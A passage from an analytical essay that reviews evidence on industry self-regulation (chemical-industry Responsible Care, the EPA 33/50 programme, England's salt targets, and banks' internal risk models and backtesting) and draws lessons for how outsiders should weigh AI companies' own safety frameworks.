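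The modelled figures are doubtful. Every accident in the second column also counts in the first, so members could not have had 6.70 accidents of the narrower kind and only 4.31 in total. The two estimates come from separate calculations, and at least one must be badly wrong. The result for all accidents is significant only at the 10% level, and the fall in fatal accidents was not significant at all.

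Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also tried matching, which compares member plants with non-member plants that have similar recorded characteristics. This method gave a much smaller estimated reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. Members recorded 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, so this would be a cut of about 30% from the 2.25 expected without the programme.

The two methods give different results because they handle hidden differences between firms differently. Matching does not adjust for them, so if members were more dangerous to begin with, it understates how much the programme helped. Instrumental variables can correct for these differences, but only if the instrument is valid. The instrument here was hazardous air pollutants as a share of a firm's toxic releases. The law already required firms to cut these pollutants, so a firm that emitted a lot of them could join Responsible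 Care at little extra cost.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that this share has no direct effect on accidents, because equipment that cleans exhaust gases doesn't stop workers falling or vessels exploding. That is reasonable, but the instrument may not be robust, because the same measure did not predict which firms were members when Li and colleagues used it for 1995 to 2010. The programme probably prevented some serious accidents in its early years, but the matching estimate is the safer guide to how many.

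### Does self-interest explain the difference?

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran suggest that members had fewer accidents but more pollution because firms had more financial reason to prevent accidents than to cut pollution. Preventing accidents saves a firm money on liability and insurance, and often takes little more than better management. Cutting pollution usually requires expensive new equipment, and some of the pollutants in the study were unregulated, so a firm might gain nothing by emitting less. If this explanation is right, firms would follow the parts of a voluntary code that save them money and neglect the rest.

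King and Lenox had reached a similar view by different reasoning. They argued that pollution hurts a chemical firm mainly by damaging its reputation, so a trade association can protect its members by improving the industry's image instead of reducing its emissions.

This explanation is plausible, but none of these researchers tested it directly by measuring what accidents and emissions cost each firm. It also raises the question of why firms needed a programme to do what was already in their interest. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran answer that senior managers often neglect safety until something forces them to look. Under Responsible Care, chief executives had to sign the yearly reports and face questions from their peers at regional meetings, and plants had to audit their own safety.

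If the programme worked by drawing attention to cheap improvements, its advantage should fade as other firms discover them. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that members no longer had significantly fewer accidents than comparable non-members between 1995 and 2010. They suggest that the benefit was limited to the early years or that the rest of the industry had caught up.

But Li and colleagues also use self-interest to explain why outside certification later made no difference to accidents, arguing that all firms follow safety rules because doing so benefits them. Since self-interest can explain both a large effect in one period and no effect in another, neither result tests that explanation well.

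Differences in reporting could also explain why the programme looks worse on pollution than on accidents. Plants report their own emissions, and King and Lenox note that members may have done so more fully than non-members. If joining made a firm measure its emissions more carefully, its reported pollution could rise even if its real pollution did not. Deaths and hospital admissions are much harder to overlook. Nobody has shown that members' reporting changed in this way.

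If self-interest is the right explanation, outsiders should put more trust in an AI company's own rules where a failure would hurt the company itself. Theft of a model is like a plant accident because the company loses something valuable. A customer's misuse of the model to harm strangers is more like pollution, because the harm falls mainly on people outside the company.

### A better reputation

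Responsible Care was also meant to improve the industry's image, and it seems to have done so. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King studied how much an accident at one chemical company harmed other companies in the industry. This harm increased after Bhopal and decreased once the industry set up the programme.

Given the record on pollution, this looks a lot like cover, because the industry gained protection from its worst performers while its members cleaned up no faster than non-members, and possibly more slowly. It probably wasn't only cover, though. If members really did have fewer serious accidents in the early years, outsiders had some reason to stop treating one company's accident as a sign of trouble at the others.

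Chris Jahn, head of the American Chemistry Council, told 3E, a company that sells regulatory information, that 2023 was the safest year yet for the council's members. They recorded 0.64 injuries per 100 full-time employees, down from 0.74 the year before, and no deaths. Jahn attributed this to the way Responsible Care had developed and to the council's training.

These figures may well be accurate, but they can't show that the programme caused the improvement. They cover only members, so they don't show whether injuries fell just as fast elsewhere. They also rest on companies' own injury records, which Levine and colleagues avoided using in California.

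### What outside certification changed

By 2002, government rules covered 75% of the activities in the original programme, up from 13% in 1988, and some companies had begun to distance themselves from Responsible Care. The association responded by making outside certification compulsory. Auditors started work under the new rule in 2005. Every member had to pass by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years.

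Outside certification met one of King's two conditions for successful self-regulation, impartial evaluation, but did little to provide the other, direct sanctions like those the government could impose on nuclear operators. It therefore offered a chance to see the effect of outside examination largely without such sanctions.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that outside certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions on average. They compared the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at plants outside the programme.

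A 2013 draft of the same study, by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, found no significant difference in percentage terms between member and non-member plants over the whole period. Members did better than non-members in some of the calculations for 2009 and 2010, which could be a delayed benefit or an effect of the recession. A simpler analysis that measured emissions in pounds could easily have found a success, because the gap between the average member plant and the average non-member plant narrowed by about 58,000 pounds a year after certification began. But members emitted more to begin with, so the same percentage cut removed more pounds. If one plant emits 200,000 pounds and another 50,000, and both cut their emissions by a fifth, the gap narrows by 30,000 pounds.

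Certification had no detectable effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents either, according to *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018), which studied 1,136 plants over the same years. Serious accidents are so rare, however, that the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

The 2014 draft covered 1,460 plants but only 150 accidents, 55 of them at members' plants, so its results are uncertain. It estimated that certification added about 0.1 accidents per 100 plants a year, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of about 0.4 to an increase of about 0.6. Members averaged 0.8 accidents per 100 plants a year, so certification could have halved their accident rate without the researchers being able to tell.

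The audit criteria may explain the lack of an effect on pollution. According to Vidovic and colleagues, a member had to show that it had a management system for setting goals, carrying them out and reviewing progress. It also had to show progress towards better performance, but the standard set no emissions limit for plants. A dirty plant with a well-run system could pass, so a certificate was weak evidence that a plant was clean.

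After certification, outsiders checked whether firms had the right procedures, but the firms still decided how much pollution to cut.

The auditors' incentives are less clear. They worked for accredited firms independent of the companies they audited, but accreditation does not determine who chooses and pays an auditor. If the chemical companies chose and paid their auditors, those auditors had the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat, who were also officially certified. The studies of Responsible Care do not test whether the auditors were lenient.

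Certifying management systems is sometimes useful. The council modelled its certificate on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that also sets no emissions limit. Vidovic and colleagues consider Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Toffel (2006) the most systematic comparisons of certified and uncertified plants. Both studies found that plants with ISO 14001 certificates cut their pollution more than uncertified plants. One possible reason the results differ from Responsible Care's is that the ISO 14001 plants had chosen certification and may have wanted to use it to improve, while Responsible Care's members had to get certified to stay in their trade association.

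Anthropic's yearly outside check on its procedures has the same limit as Responsible Care certification. The check can reveal that staff skipped a test or missed a deadline, but not that they misjudged how dangerous a model is.

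## What government enforcement and public targets add to company pledges

Even after outside audits began in 2005, Responsible Care had no emissions limit for plants and no serious penalties. Governments can provide inspectors with legal powers, fines, targets that companies didn't write, and a public record of each plant's emissions, which a trade association usually can't. Several programmes in the United States and England added some of these to voluntary promises, and researchers have measured the results.

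### Who keeps a promise to police itself

American regulators sometimes invite companies to find, report and fix their own violations, and companies that do so can expect a lighter penalty. A promise to do this is easy to make, so a facility could use it as cover and change nothing. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to find out when such promises led to better compliance.

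Facilities were more likely to follow through on their promises if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. They were also more likely to do so if they had promised without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to follow through.

Surveillance and threats both put pressure on a firm, but at different times, which may explain why only surveillance helped. A threat aimed at a particular facility mostly affects whether it makes the promise, and a manager who signs to make the threat go away has what he wanted as soon as he signs. Surveillance continues afterwards and raises the chance that someone will notice a broken promise, which is $p$ in the deterrence inequality. Surveillance of competitors probably helps too, because a facility that spends money on compliance is then less likely to lose business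 to one that doesn't.

Short and Toffel explain the pattern through managers' motives. Some managers want to obey the law because they think it is right, and regulators can encourage or undermine that motive. A simpler explanation is that threats bring in reluctant facilities that would never have volunteered. The difference in follow-through is consistent with both explanations. If threats undermine good motives, threatening a willing facility makes it behave worse. If threats only bring in reluctant facilities, they do no harm, but a promise made under threat is weaker evidence of good conduct.

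These findings don't show that penalties are unnecessary, because the Clean Air Act applied to every facility in the study, including those that signed without an explicit threat. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary deterrence. Their results therefore give little support for relying on AI companies' safety frameworks where there are no legal requirements.

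The result for poor performers resembles Boudreau's finding for badly managed factories in Bangladesh. Promises seem to have the least effect on the firms that most need to change. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat did improve, but they faced closure.

The link between surveillance and follow-through may not be entirely causal, because regulators chose which facilities to inspect. For example, they may have inspected large plants more often, and those plants also have more staff to run a compliance programme. But frequent inspections also create a bias in the other direction, because they uncover more violations and make closely watched facilities look worse than they are.

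### A public target with no penalty for missing it

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched its first large voluntary programme, 33/50, in 1991. It asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. The government set these targets, and the data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register that companies must report to by law. But the EPA could not penalise a company for refusing to join, dropping out or missing the targets.

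Of the 10,167 companies that the EPA invited, 1,294 joined. Each filed a plan for reducing its releases, and more than 82% of the plans named a specific target (Innes and Sam, 2008, *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*). In return, the companies got certificates, a mention in the EPA's reports and some technical help.

The EPA announced that releases had halved by 1994, a year early. Some of that fall had nothing to do with the programme. The EPA counted reductions from 1988 but sent the first invitations in 1991, and an international treaty was also phasing out two of the 17 chemicals. Companies that never joined also cut their releases by 42.9% between 1990 and 1996, compared with 59.3% for members.

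The dispute is about whether the programme caused the remaining gap. Members were very different from non-members beforehand. In Innes and Sam's sample, members averaged about 34,000 employees, compared with 5,000 at the other firms, and had received about 13 clean-air inspections in the previous two years, compared with fewer than 3.

Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, tried to correct for these differences in the chemical industry and found that joining led to a significant fall in releases between 1991 and 1993. It also lowered firms' current return on investment, which suggests that members spent real money. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, then looked at 19 industry groups and attributed the fall to a general trend. (The Khanna who worked with Damon is Madhu Khanna. Vidovic's co-author is Neha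 Khanna.)

A general trend can look like the programme's effect because nobody was a member before 1991, so every observation of a member comes from the later years. Suppose every company's releases fall by 10% a year for unrelated reasons, such as better equipment. Three years after joining, a member's releases will be 27% lower, and an analyst who ignores the date can mistake much of that fall for the programme's effect. Allowing for the date subtracts the fall that non-members had in the same years, which in this example is the full 27%.

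But time trends can't fully explain the early results. Innes and Sam controlled for each year separately in a sample of 319 manufacturing firms and still concluded that the programme reduced pollution.

Researchers next tried to settle the matter with data on individual plants, because a company counted as a member even if only one of its plants took part. Company-level figures therefore mixed participating plants with non-participating ones. Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA’s Voluntary 33/50 Program*, found that participating plants cut their releases significantly faster than others. The effect looked weaker when they used company-level membership.

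Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, also used plant data and came to the opposite conclusion. Their main sample was narrower, covering only plants whose publicly traded parent companies had joined. Within it, they compared plants that had made their own commitment with those that hadn't. Their raw figures show how much the result depends on the choice of sample.

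| Fall in releases, 1991 to 1995 | Participants | Non-participants |
|---|---|---|
| All companies in the EPA's data | 41.8% | 30.4% |
| Publicly traded companies in the sample | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| All plants of member companies | 52.3% | 39.5% |
| Plants of publicly traded member companies in the sample | 46.3% | 42.8% |

Participants cut their releases by much more than non-participants in the full data, but by only slightly more, or slightly less, among publicly traded companies. Vidovic and Khanna therefore repeated their analysis on 8,583 plants, where participants had cut their releases by 50.9% and the others by 38.6%. After adjusting for other differences between the plants, they again found no significant effect of participation.

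They conclude that plants would have cut their releases anyway, but their main estimates don't rule out a large benefit. Only 126 of the 2,034 plants in the main sample took part. In the first of their three main models, the point estimate is that releases at participating plants were about 43% lower than they would otherwise have been, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 75% lower to 29% higher. The second model gives a similar result. The third, which accounts for the number of government inspections, gives a statistically significant reduction of about 57%.

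However, when Vidovic and Khanna applied Bi and Khanna's method to their own data, participating plants appeared to have increased their releases, though the result was significant only at the 10% level. This reversed the sign of Bi and Khanna's estimate, so the effect they found is not secure. Most of the fall that the EPA celebrated would probably have happened without 33/50. It is still unclear whether the programme reduced releases any further, and Vidovic and Khanna count three earlier studies on each side.

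The public register may have mattered more than the pledge. The EPA started it shortly before 33/50, and it exposed both members and non-members, so any pressure it created would appear in these studies as part of the general trend. Nobody has separated its effect from those of other changes around that time. The register also made the dispute possible by letting researchers see what non-members emitted. Vidovic and Khanna contrast it with the government's voluntary register of greenhouse-gas cuts, where other researchers found that companies had reported selectively. AI companies' safety results are closer to the voluntary register, since each company largely decides what to measure and how much to publish.

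### Lighter inspection as a reward for joining

Companies may have joined 33/50 hoping for less scrutiny from regulators. The EPA said that a member would "receive no relief from normal enforcement attention". Innes and Sam tested whether that was true.

A clean-air enforcement action in 1989 or 1990 raised a firm's probability of joining the programme by about 12 percentage points. After the programme began, the chance that a member's plant would get at least one inspection in a given year fell from 32.3% to 30.2%, while at non-members' plants it rose from 25.4% to 28.2%. Enforcement actions became more common for both groups, but the increase was smaller for members. These changes are small, and the average number of inspections per plant rose by about the same amount in both groups. But after adjusting for differences such as size and past violations, Innes and Sam concluded that regulators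 rewarded members with less scrutiny.

Responsible Care members got a similar benefit, although an industry association ran that programme and the government had promised nothing. *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) examines inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace-safety agency. It concentrates on planned inspections, which don't depend on how a plant is performing at the time. Other inspections follow an accident or a complaint, so a safer plant gets fewer of them even if the agency gives members no special treatment. Members had fewer planned inspections, and possibly more lenient ones, but the drop was too small to lower their overall chance of being inspected.

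Inspecting firms less often in return for joining a programme can be sensible. A regulator with few inspectors should send them where the problems are, and if the firms that join really are the careful ones, it loses little by visiting them less. Innes and Sam argue that promising lighter treatment may even be good policy, because it gives firms a reason to join and cut pollution.

Skipping inspections of members makes sense only if members are safer than non-members, which is doubtful for Responsible Care after 1995, given what Li and colleagues found about accidents. The agency may have learned little from membership about which plants were safe, and skipping inspections that prevent injuries allows more people to get hurt.

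Regulators may place similar trust in firms that report their own violations. According to Boston College's *Is Voluntary Disclosure a Signal of Effective Self-Policing?*, a summary of research on the Clean Air Act, regulators treat voluntary disclosure as a sign that a facility polices itself well. Disclosure is better evidence than membership because disclosing has a downside for the facility. But if regulators respond by ending surveillance permanently, they remove a condition that Short and Toffel associate with firms keeping their promises.

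### Promising enough to prevent a law

Another reason for firms to regulate themselves is to stop the government from doing it. In Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model (*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, 2000), citizens who want less pollution can campaign for a law, but campaigning is expensive because they have to inform themselves, organise and lobby. Firms can therefore cut pollution just enough to make a campaign not worth the trouble.

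In a simplified version, let $V(L)$ be what the law would be worth to citizens, $V(s)$ the value of the firms' voluntary effort, and $K$ the cost of campaigning. Citizens stay at home as long as

$$V(s) \geq V(L) - K$$

Suppose the law would be worth $100 million to citizens and a campaign for it would cost them $30 million. Firms then have to offer cuts worth $70 million. If the campaign cost $90 million, cuts worth $10 million would be enough. The voluntary cuts are always worth less to citizens than the law, and the difference equals the cost of getting the law passed.

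Citizens don't necessarily lose by this. They get $70 million of benefits without a campaign, as much as they would have kept after paying for one, and the firms avoid a stricter law. Maxwell and colleagues set out conditions under which self-regulation leaves nobody worse off once the costs of influencing policy are included. But the model also implies that firms will offer only as much as they need to in order to prevent a stricter law. Where the people at risk are scattered, poorly informed or unaware of the risk, campaigning is hard and firms can offer little.

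Maxwell and colleagues tested the theory by using membership of conservation groups as a measure of how likely tighter regulation was. Firms released less toxic pollution where membership rose. This fits the theory, but conservation groups could have influenced firms in other ways, such as by embarrassing them locally or suing them. Evidence from other studies is mixed. Innes and Sam found that companies were more likely to join 33/50 if they operated in states where the Sierra Club, an environmental group, had more members per resident. Vidovic and Khanna found no such pattern among individual plants of member companies.

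The theory seems to conflict with Short and Toffel's finding that promises made under an explicit threat were less likely to be kept. One difference is that the threat of a new law applies to a whole industry and ends only if pollution falls enough to satisfy the public, while a threat against one facility may end as soon as the facility signs a document. Firms will do as much as they need to remove the threat, so the effect on pollution depends on whether that requires lower emissions or only a signature.

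The threat of a law also complicates studies that compare members of voluntary programmes with non-members, because it gives every polluter a reason to clean up. If both groups improve equally, the comparison shows no effect, even though the threat has worked. This may explain some of the programmes' disappointing results, but those results would then be evidence for the threat of regulation rather than for the programmes.

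AI companies have a strong interest in preventing strict laws, and their safety frameworks could help them do so. Once politicians lose interest, a company can usually amend a policy it published to deter a law, whereas a chemical company that installed a filter for the same reason would still have the filter.

### Salt in English food

England is a rare case where the government gave up some of its role while the food industry kept making voluntary pledges. From 2003 to 2010, a government agency led a campaign to reduce salt in food. It set targets for manufacturers and monitored their progress, although no law required them to comply. In 2011, a new government replaced this arrangement with the Public Health Responsibility Deal, a partnership that gave the industry more freedom to set and monitor its own targets.

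Laverty, Kypridemos and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the impact of the Public Health Responsibility Deal on salt intake*, measured changes in how much salt people ate. They used 24-hour urine samples from surveys, which are more reliable than asking people about their diet and don't depend on anything the food companies reported. The table gives the average fall in daily intake each year.

| | Government targets, 2003 to 2010 | Responsibility Deal, from 2011 |
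|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.20 g | 0.11 g |
| Women | 0.12 g | 0.07 g |

Salt intake kept falling after 2011, but only a little over half as fast as before. After seven years, the average man was eating about 0.6 grams a day more than he would have on the earlier trend.

The researchers used this difference in a computer simulation of the population's health and estimated that the change of policy led to about 9,900 extra cases of cardiovascular disease and 1,500 of stomach cancer between 2011 and 2018. They projected another 26,000 cases of cardiovascular disease and 3,800 of stomach cancer by 2025 if nothing changed. The published ranges, such as 20,000 to 31,000 for the projected cardiovascular cases, cover only the middle half of the simulation's results, so the uncertainty is greater than a reader used to 95% intervals would assume.

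The study's main weakness is its assumption that salt intake would have kept falling at the old rate. An interrupted time series, the method it used, compares the trend after an event with the trend before it. It can't separate the effect of a policy change from that of anything else that slowed the decline at about the same time. Manufacturers presumably made the easiest cuts first, so progress would probably have slowed under any policy. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, which collects scientists' reactions to new research, offered the related explanation that many people dislike unsalted food and that salt helps preserve it. The expert suggested replacing some of the salt with potassium chloride rather than legislating.

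The same expert doubted the estimates for stomach cancer, because infection with the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* and other causes of stomach inflammation are probably far more important than salt. That objection affects the estimated harm to health but not the finding that the decline slowed. Most of the estimated harm would remain even without the stomach cancers, since cardiovascular cases greatly outnumber them.

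Laverty and colleagues conclude that partnerships without robust and independent target-setting, monitoring and enforcement are unlikely to produce the best results for health. Their evidence is more relevant to target-setting and monitoring than to enforcement, because companies were free to ignore the targets in both periods. Improvement slowed after the state stopped setting the targets and checking progress. The change probably caused some of the slowdown, but the study can't show how much.

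### Pooling the results of many schemes

The most systematic attempt to find a pattern across voluntary environmental programmes is by Darnall and Sides, who combined nine studies published between 1999 and 2007. According to Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008), a news report on their work, the programmes fell short of expectations. Darnall's explanation was that members may be meeting a programme's requirements while companies outside it set themselves stronger goals, and that specific, challenging goals lead to better performance. That would fit Responsible Care, whose codes were vague. It fits 33/50 less well, because that programme had a precise national target and its effect is still in dispute.

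A 2007 review of several case studies, published in the magazine Resources, was somewhat more favourable. It concluded that voluntary efforts have a role, but it found no truly convincing evidence of dramatic environmental improvements and advised against relying on them where the public wants major changes in behaviour.

These reviews deserve moderate confidence at most. Nine studies is a small number when the United States alone had more than 200 regional and national programmes, plus others run by states and towns. Researchers have also repeatedly studied the same few programmes. Studies of the same programme partly cover the same companies, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems. Darnall and Sides also had to combine different kinds of outcome, including changes in pollution, recycling and the time a plant spent in breach of the rules.

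Pooling studies doesn't remove self-selection bias either if most of them failed to correct for it. Researchers can also only study a programme if someone has recorded what members and non-members did. They could study 33/50 because the law required both groups to report their emissions. Programmes that kept no such records, or kept them private, are missing from the reviews, and there is little reason to think they were more successful than the ones included.

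## Banks, cars and drug trials where firms measured themselves

Companies that joined 33/50 reported their own emissions, but the figures did not change what the law required of them. A large bank's own figures often do, because regulators let it estimate the risk of its loans and trades, then use those estimates to set how much capital it must hold. Carmakers arranged the laboratory tests that determined whether they could sell a car, and medical researchers could once choose which result to present as the main one after seeing the data. An AI company is in much the same position when its own test results determine which safeguards it needs.

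### How a bank's estimate sets its capital

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners rather than from depositors and other lenders. The owners lose money first when loans go bad, so a bank with more capital can survive bigger losses. Banks usually prefer to hold less capital because borrowed money is cheaper, so regulators set a minimum.

The Basel Committee, an international group of bank regulators, agreed on the first common capital rules in 1988. Banks had to hold the same capital against every unsecured company loan, however risky the company, which gave them a reason to pick riskier borrowers who paid more interest. Basel II, a revised agreement that took effect in 2007, let a bank use its own models to measure risk if its supervisor approved them.

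The main input is the bank's estimate of the chance that a borrower will default within a year. A formula set by regulators turns this estimate into a risk weight, and for a loan without collateral

$$\text{capital} = 8\% \times \text{risk weight} \times \text{loan}$$

For example, the median estimate for German company loans was a 0.38% chance of default, which gives a risk weight of 65%. A €10 million loan then requires about €520,000 of capital. A bank that estimated 0.54% instead would need about €610,000.

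Banks had less freedom in how they measured themselves than AI companies have. Regulators wrote the formula and defined exactly what the estimate had to measure. Supervisors approved a model only after the bank had used it internally for at least three years, and the bank had to check it against real defaults every year.

### One borrower with two estimates

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, tested these estimates with the German central bank's register of large loans. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the data adopted the model-based approach, but they were the biggest and made about half of the loans. Supervisors approved their models one portfolio at a time, so for several years each bank had some loans whose estimates determined its capital and others whose models were still waiting for approval. It had to estimate the chance of default for both.

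If two of these banks lend to the same manufacturer and only one of the loans has moved to the new rules, their estimates of the chance that it defaults within a year should still agree on average. Behn and colleagues found that the estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they determined how much capital the bank had to hold, even for the same firm in the same year.

The averages for all the loans these banks made, from 2008 to 2012, show which estimates were wrong.

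| | Estimate determined capital | Estimate did not yet determine capital |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of default within a year | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Loans that did default within a year | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Interest rate charged | 8.8% | 7.9% |

In a 2016 working-paper version, Behn and colleagues put the underprediction of defaults at 0.5 to 1 percentage points. If 2.6% of loans default, that error amounts to about a fifth to two-fifths of all defaults.

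Lack of skill is a poor explanation for the underprediction, because the banks slightly overpredicted defaults where their estimates did not affect capital. Supervisors also tended to approve the best models first, and the approved models were slightly better at distinguishing risky borrowers from safe ones. The underprediction appeared every year, through a recession and a recovery. The Gujarat auditors behaved similarly, reporting more honestly on plants they had been assigned than on plants that had hired them.

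The banks seem to have known which loans were risky, since they charged higher interest on them. This evidence is weaker, because the researchers had to infer the rates from repayment patterns and company accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

### More understatement where it saved more

If banks were understating risk on purpose to save capital, they should have understated it most where that saved the most capital. The capital formula is steepest for safe borrowers, so lowering a small risk estimate saves more than lowering a large one by the same amount. Behn and colleagues sorted the loans into four equal groups by estimated risk. In the safest group, banks had estimated a 0.06% chance of default, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted, roughly nine times the estimate. In the riskiest group, defaults were only 1.2 times the estimate.

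Honest mistakes could produce part of this pattern. The group with the lowest default estimates will always include some borrowers that a bank rated too favourably by accident. But if mistakes were the only cause, the riskiest group should have defaulted less often than predicted, and it defaulted more often.

Comparing banks with one another avoids this problem. Among loans under the new rules, banks with little capital gave lower risk estimates for the same firm in the same year than banks with plenty. Banks that depended more on lending for their income also gave lower estimates. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, also found that among banks that had lent jointly to the same borrower, those short of capital reported lower risk.

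None of this required fraud, and Behn and colleagues do not allege any. A supervisor would have noticed if banks had cut their estimates for existing borrowers when the new rules began to apply, and banks did not do so. But by 2010, the understatement was about one percentage point greater for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. Bank staff may have stopped entering unfavourable impressions, such as doubts about a firm's managers, into the models.

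There is also an innocent explanation, known as the winner's curse. When several banks compete for a borrower, the one whose model estimates the lowest risk can offer the best terms and win the loan. Each bank then ends up with borrowers whose risk its own model underestimates, even if nobody deliberately lowered an estimate. Behn and colleagues can't exclude this, but they think the higher interest rates suggest the banks knew about the risk.

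Whatever the cause, the banks held too little capital. Using actual default rates in the formula would have raised the requirement on the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. Supervisors missed the problem partly because they examined one model at a time, and each had too few defaults to distinguish bias from bad luck, whereas the researchers could pool about 238,000 yearly loan records.

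Regulators responded in Basel III, the next agreement, by limiting how low an estimate can go and how much capital a bank can save by using its own models. Behn and colleagues support such limits and favour simpler rules that leave banks less discretion. They doubt that models written by supervisors would solve the problem, because banks would adapt their lending to those models too.

*Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (Colliard, 2015) gives a theoretical reason to worry about uniform capital minimums. They restrict the safest banks most, since those banks would otherwise need the least capital. The safest banks then lend less, interest rates rise, and riskier banks gain more from understating their risk in order to lend. The model can't be used to determine whether this effect is large in practice.

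### Backtesting a bank's trading limit

A bank has to wait a year to check an estimate of default, but it can check its predictions of trading losses every day. Banks that use their own models for trading risk calculate a value at risk, which is a loss they expect to exceed on only 1% of days. Backtesting compares these predictions with actual results. A year has about 250 trading days, so if a bank's model is accurate, its losses should exceed the value at risk about 2.5 times a year.

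Regulators call each of these days an exception. The current version of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* sorts banks into three zones, like a traffic light, by the number of exceptions in the past 12 months. The zone determines the multiplier that converts the model's risk figure into required capital.

| Zone | Exceptions | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 |
| Amber | 5 | 1.70 |
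| Amber | 6 | 1.76 |
| Amber | 7 | 1.83 |
| Amber | 8 | 1.88 |
| Amber | 9 | 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 |

A bank in the red zone therefore needs a third more capital for the same reported risk, and its supervisor may stop it from using the model. If a bank can't produce the figures for a day, that day counts as an exception, so the bank can't hide a bad result by losing the data.

Let $q$ be the true chance that a day's loss exceeds the limit. If days are independent, the chance of exactly $k$ exceptions in a year is

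$$P(k) = \binom{250}{k} q^k (1-q)^{250-k}$$

An honest and accurate bank has $q = 1\%$. A bank that understates its risk sets its limit too low and exceeds it more often. The next table uses the odds in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. The first column assumes that trading results follow a normal distribution, or bell curve.

| How far the limit is understated | True chance of exceeding it each day | Expected exceptions a year | Chance of amber or red | Chance of red |
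|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1% | 2.5 | 11% | 0.03% |
| 12% | 2% | 5 | 56% | 3% |
| 19% | 3% | 7.5 | 87% | 22% |
| 29% | 5% | 12.5 | 99.5% | 81% |

One year of backtesting catches large understatements well but often misses small ones. A bank that understates its limit by 12% stays in the green zone 44% of the time, while 11% of banks with accurate limits leave it by chance. Raising the cut-off from five exceptions to seven would reduce the share of accurate banks flagged to 1.4%, but 76% of banks understating by 12% would then go unflagged. The Committee uses three zones because no single cut-off keeps both error rates low.

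Understatement is easier to detect over several years. If the bank understating by 12% continues for three years, its chance of staying green throughout falls to about 8%. This calculation assumes that losses are independent, but real trading losses cluster in crises, so an honest bank can have several exceptions in a bad month.

### Why the penalty may not deter

The Committee chose the multipliers mainly to restore missing capital. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the bank's limit covers 98% of days rather than 99%, and raising the multiplier from 1.50 to 1.70 adds 13%, which is roughly the shortfall. A bank therefore pays about what it saved, and only if it is caught. In the deterrence inequality, $F$ is about equal to $G$ while $p$ is well below one, so a bank can expect to gain by understating its risk.

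By a rough calculation from the two tables, the honest bank's multiplier averages 1.53, because bad luck sometimes raises it. A bank that understates its limit by 12% has an average multiplier of 1.66, but it applies that to a risk figure 12% too low, so it needs about 4% less capital than the honest bank. A bank that understates by 29% is nearly always caught, yet it needs about 8% less capital than the honest bank because the multiplier stops at 2.00. It also gets the saving at once and the penalty only later. The supervisor's power to withdraw the model makes honesty worthwhile, provided banks expect supervisors to use that power.

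Sizova (2022), in *Banks' Next Top Model*, also concludes that the penalties are too weak, using data on 17 banks from 2002 to 2019. Banks that had understated their risk more were less likely to report switching to a model that would raise their capital requirement. Sizova criticises Basel III for halving the extra charge for exceptions. That criticism needs qualifying, because the maximum extra charge is a third of the starting multiplier under both Basel III and the older rules, where the multiplier ran from 3.0 to 4.0.

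Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, studied when 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe exceeded their limits from 2002 to 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 of these exceptions a quarter, close to the 0.63 that accurate models would produce. But the average was only 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, which would have made the models look cautious before the financial crisis. It rose to 1.52 from 2007 to 2009 and fell to 0.15 afterwards.

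A drop of one standard deviation in a bank's own capital also led to 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, about twice the usual number. Greater risk-taking alone can't explain this, because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher limit and still exceed it on 1% of days.

The pattern could still be a coincidence if the banks with the worst models also lost the most capital in the crisis. Begley and colleagues therefore compared banks just either side of the line between the green and amber zones. A bank in the green zone has a strong reason to stay there, while one that has just left already faces extra scrutiny and has less to lose. Banks just over the line had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just under it. Some increase was likely anyway because exceptions tend to come in runs, but a bank's modelling skill is unlikely to change much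 between its fourth exception and its fifth.

The banks seem to have used their freedom to choose assumptions. When they were short of capital, their reported risk responded less to recent market swings. An AI company that is running out of money or falling behind competitors would have a similar reason to choose favourable assumptions, so outsiders would have reason to discount its results at that time.

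### Nothing to backtest

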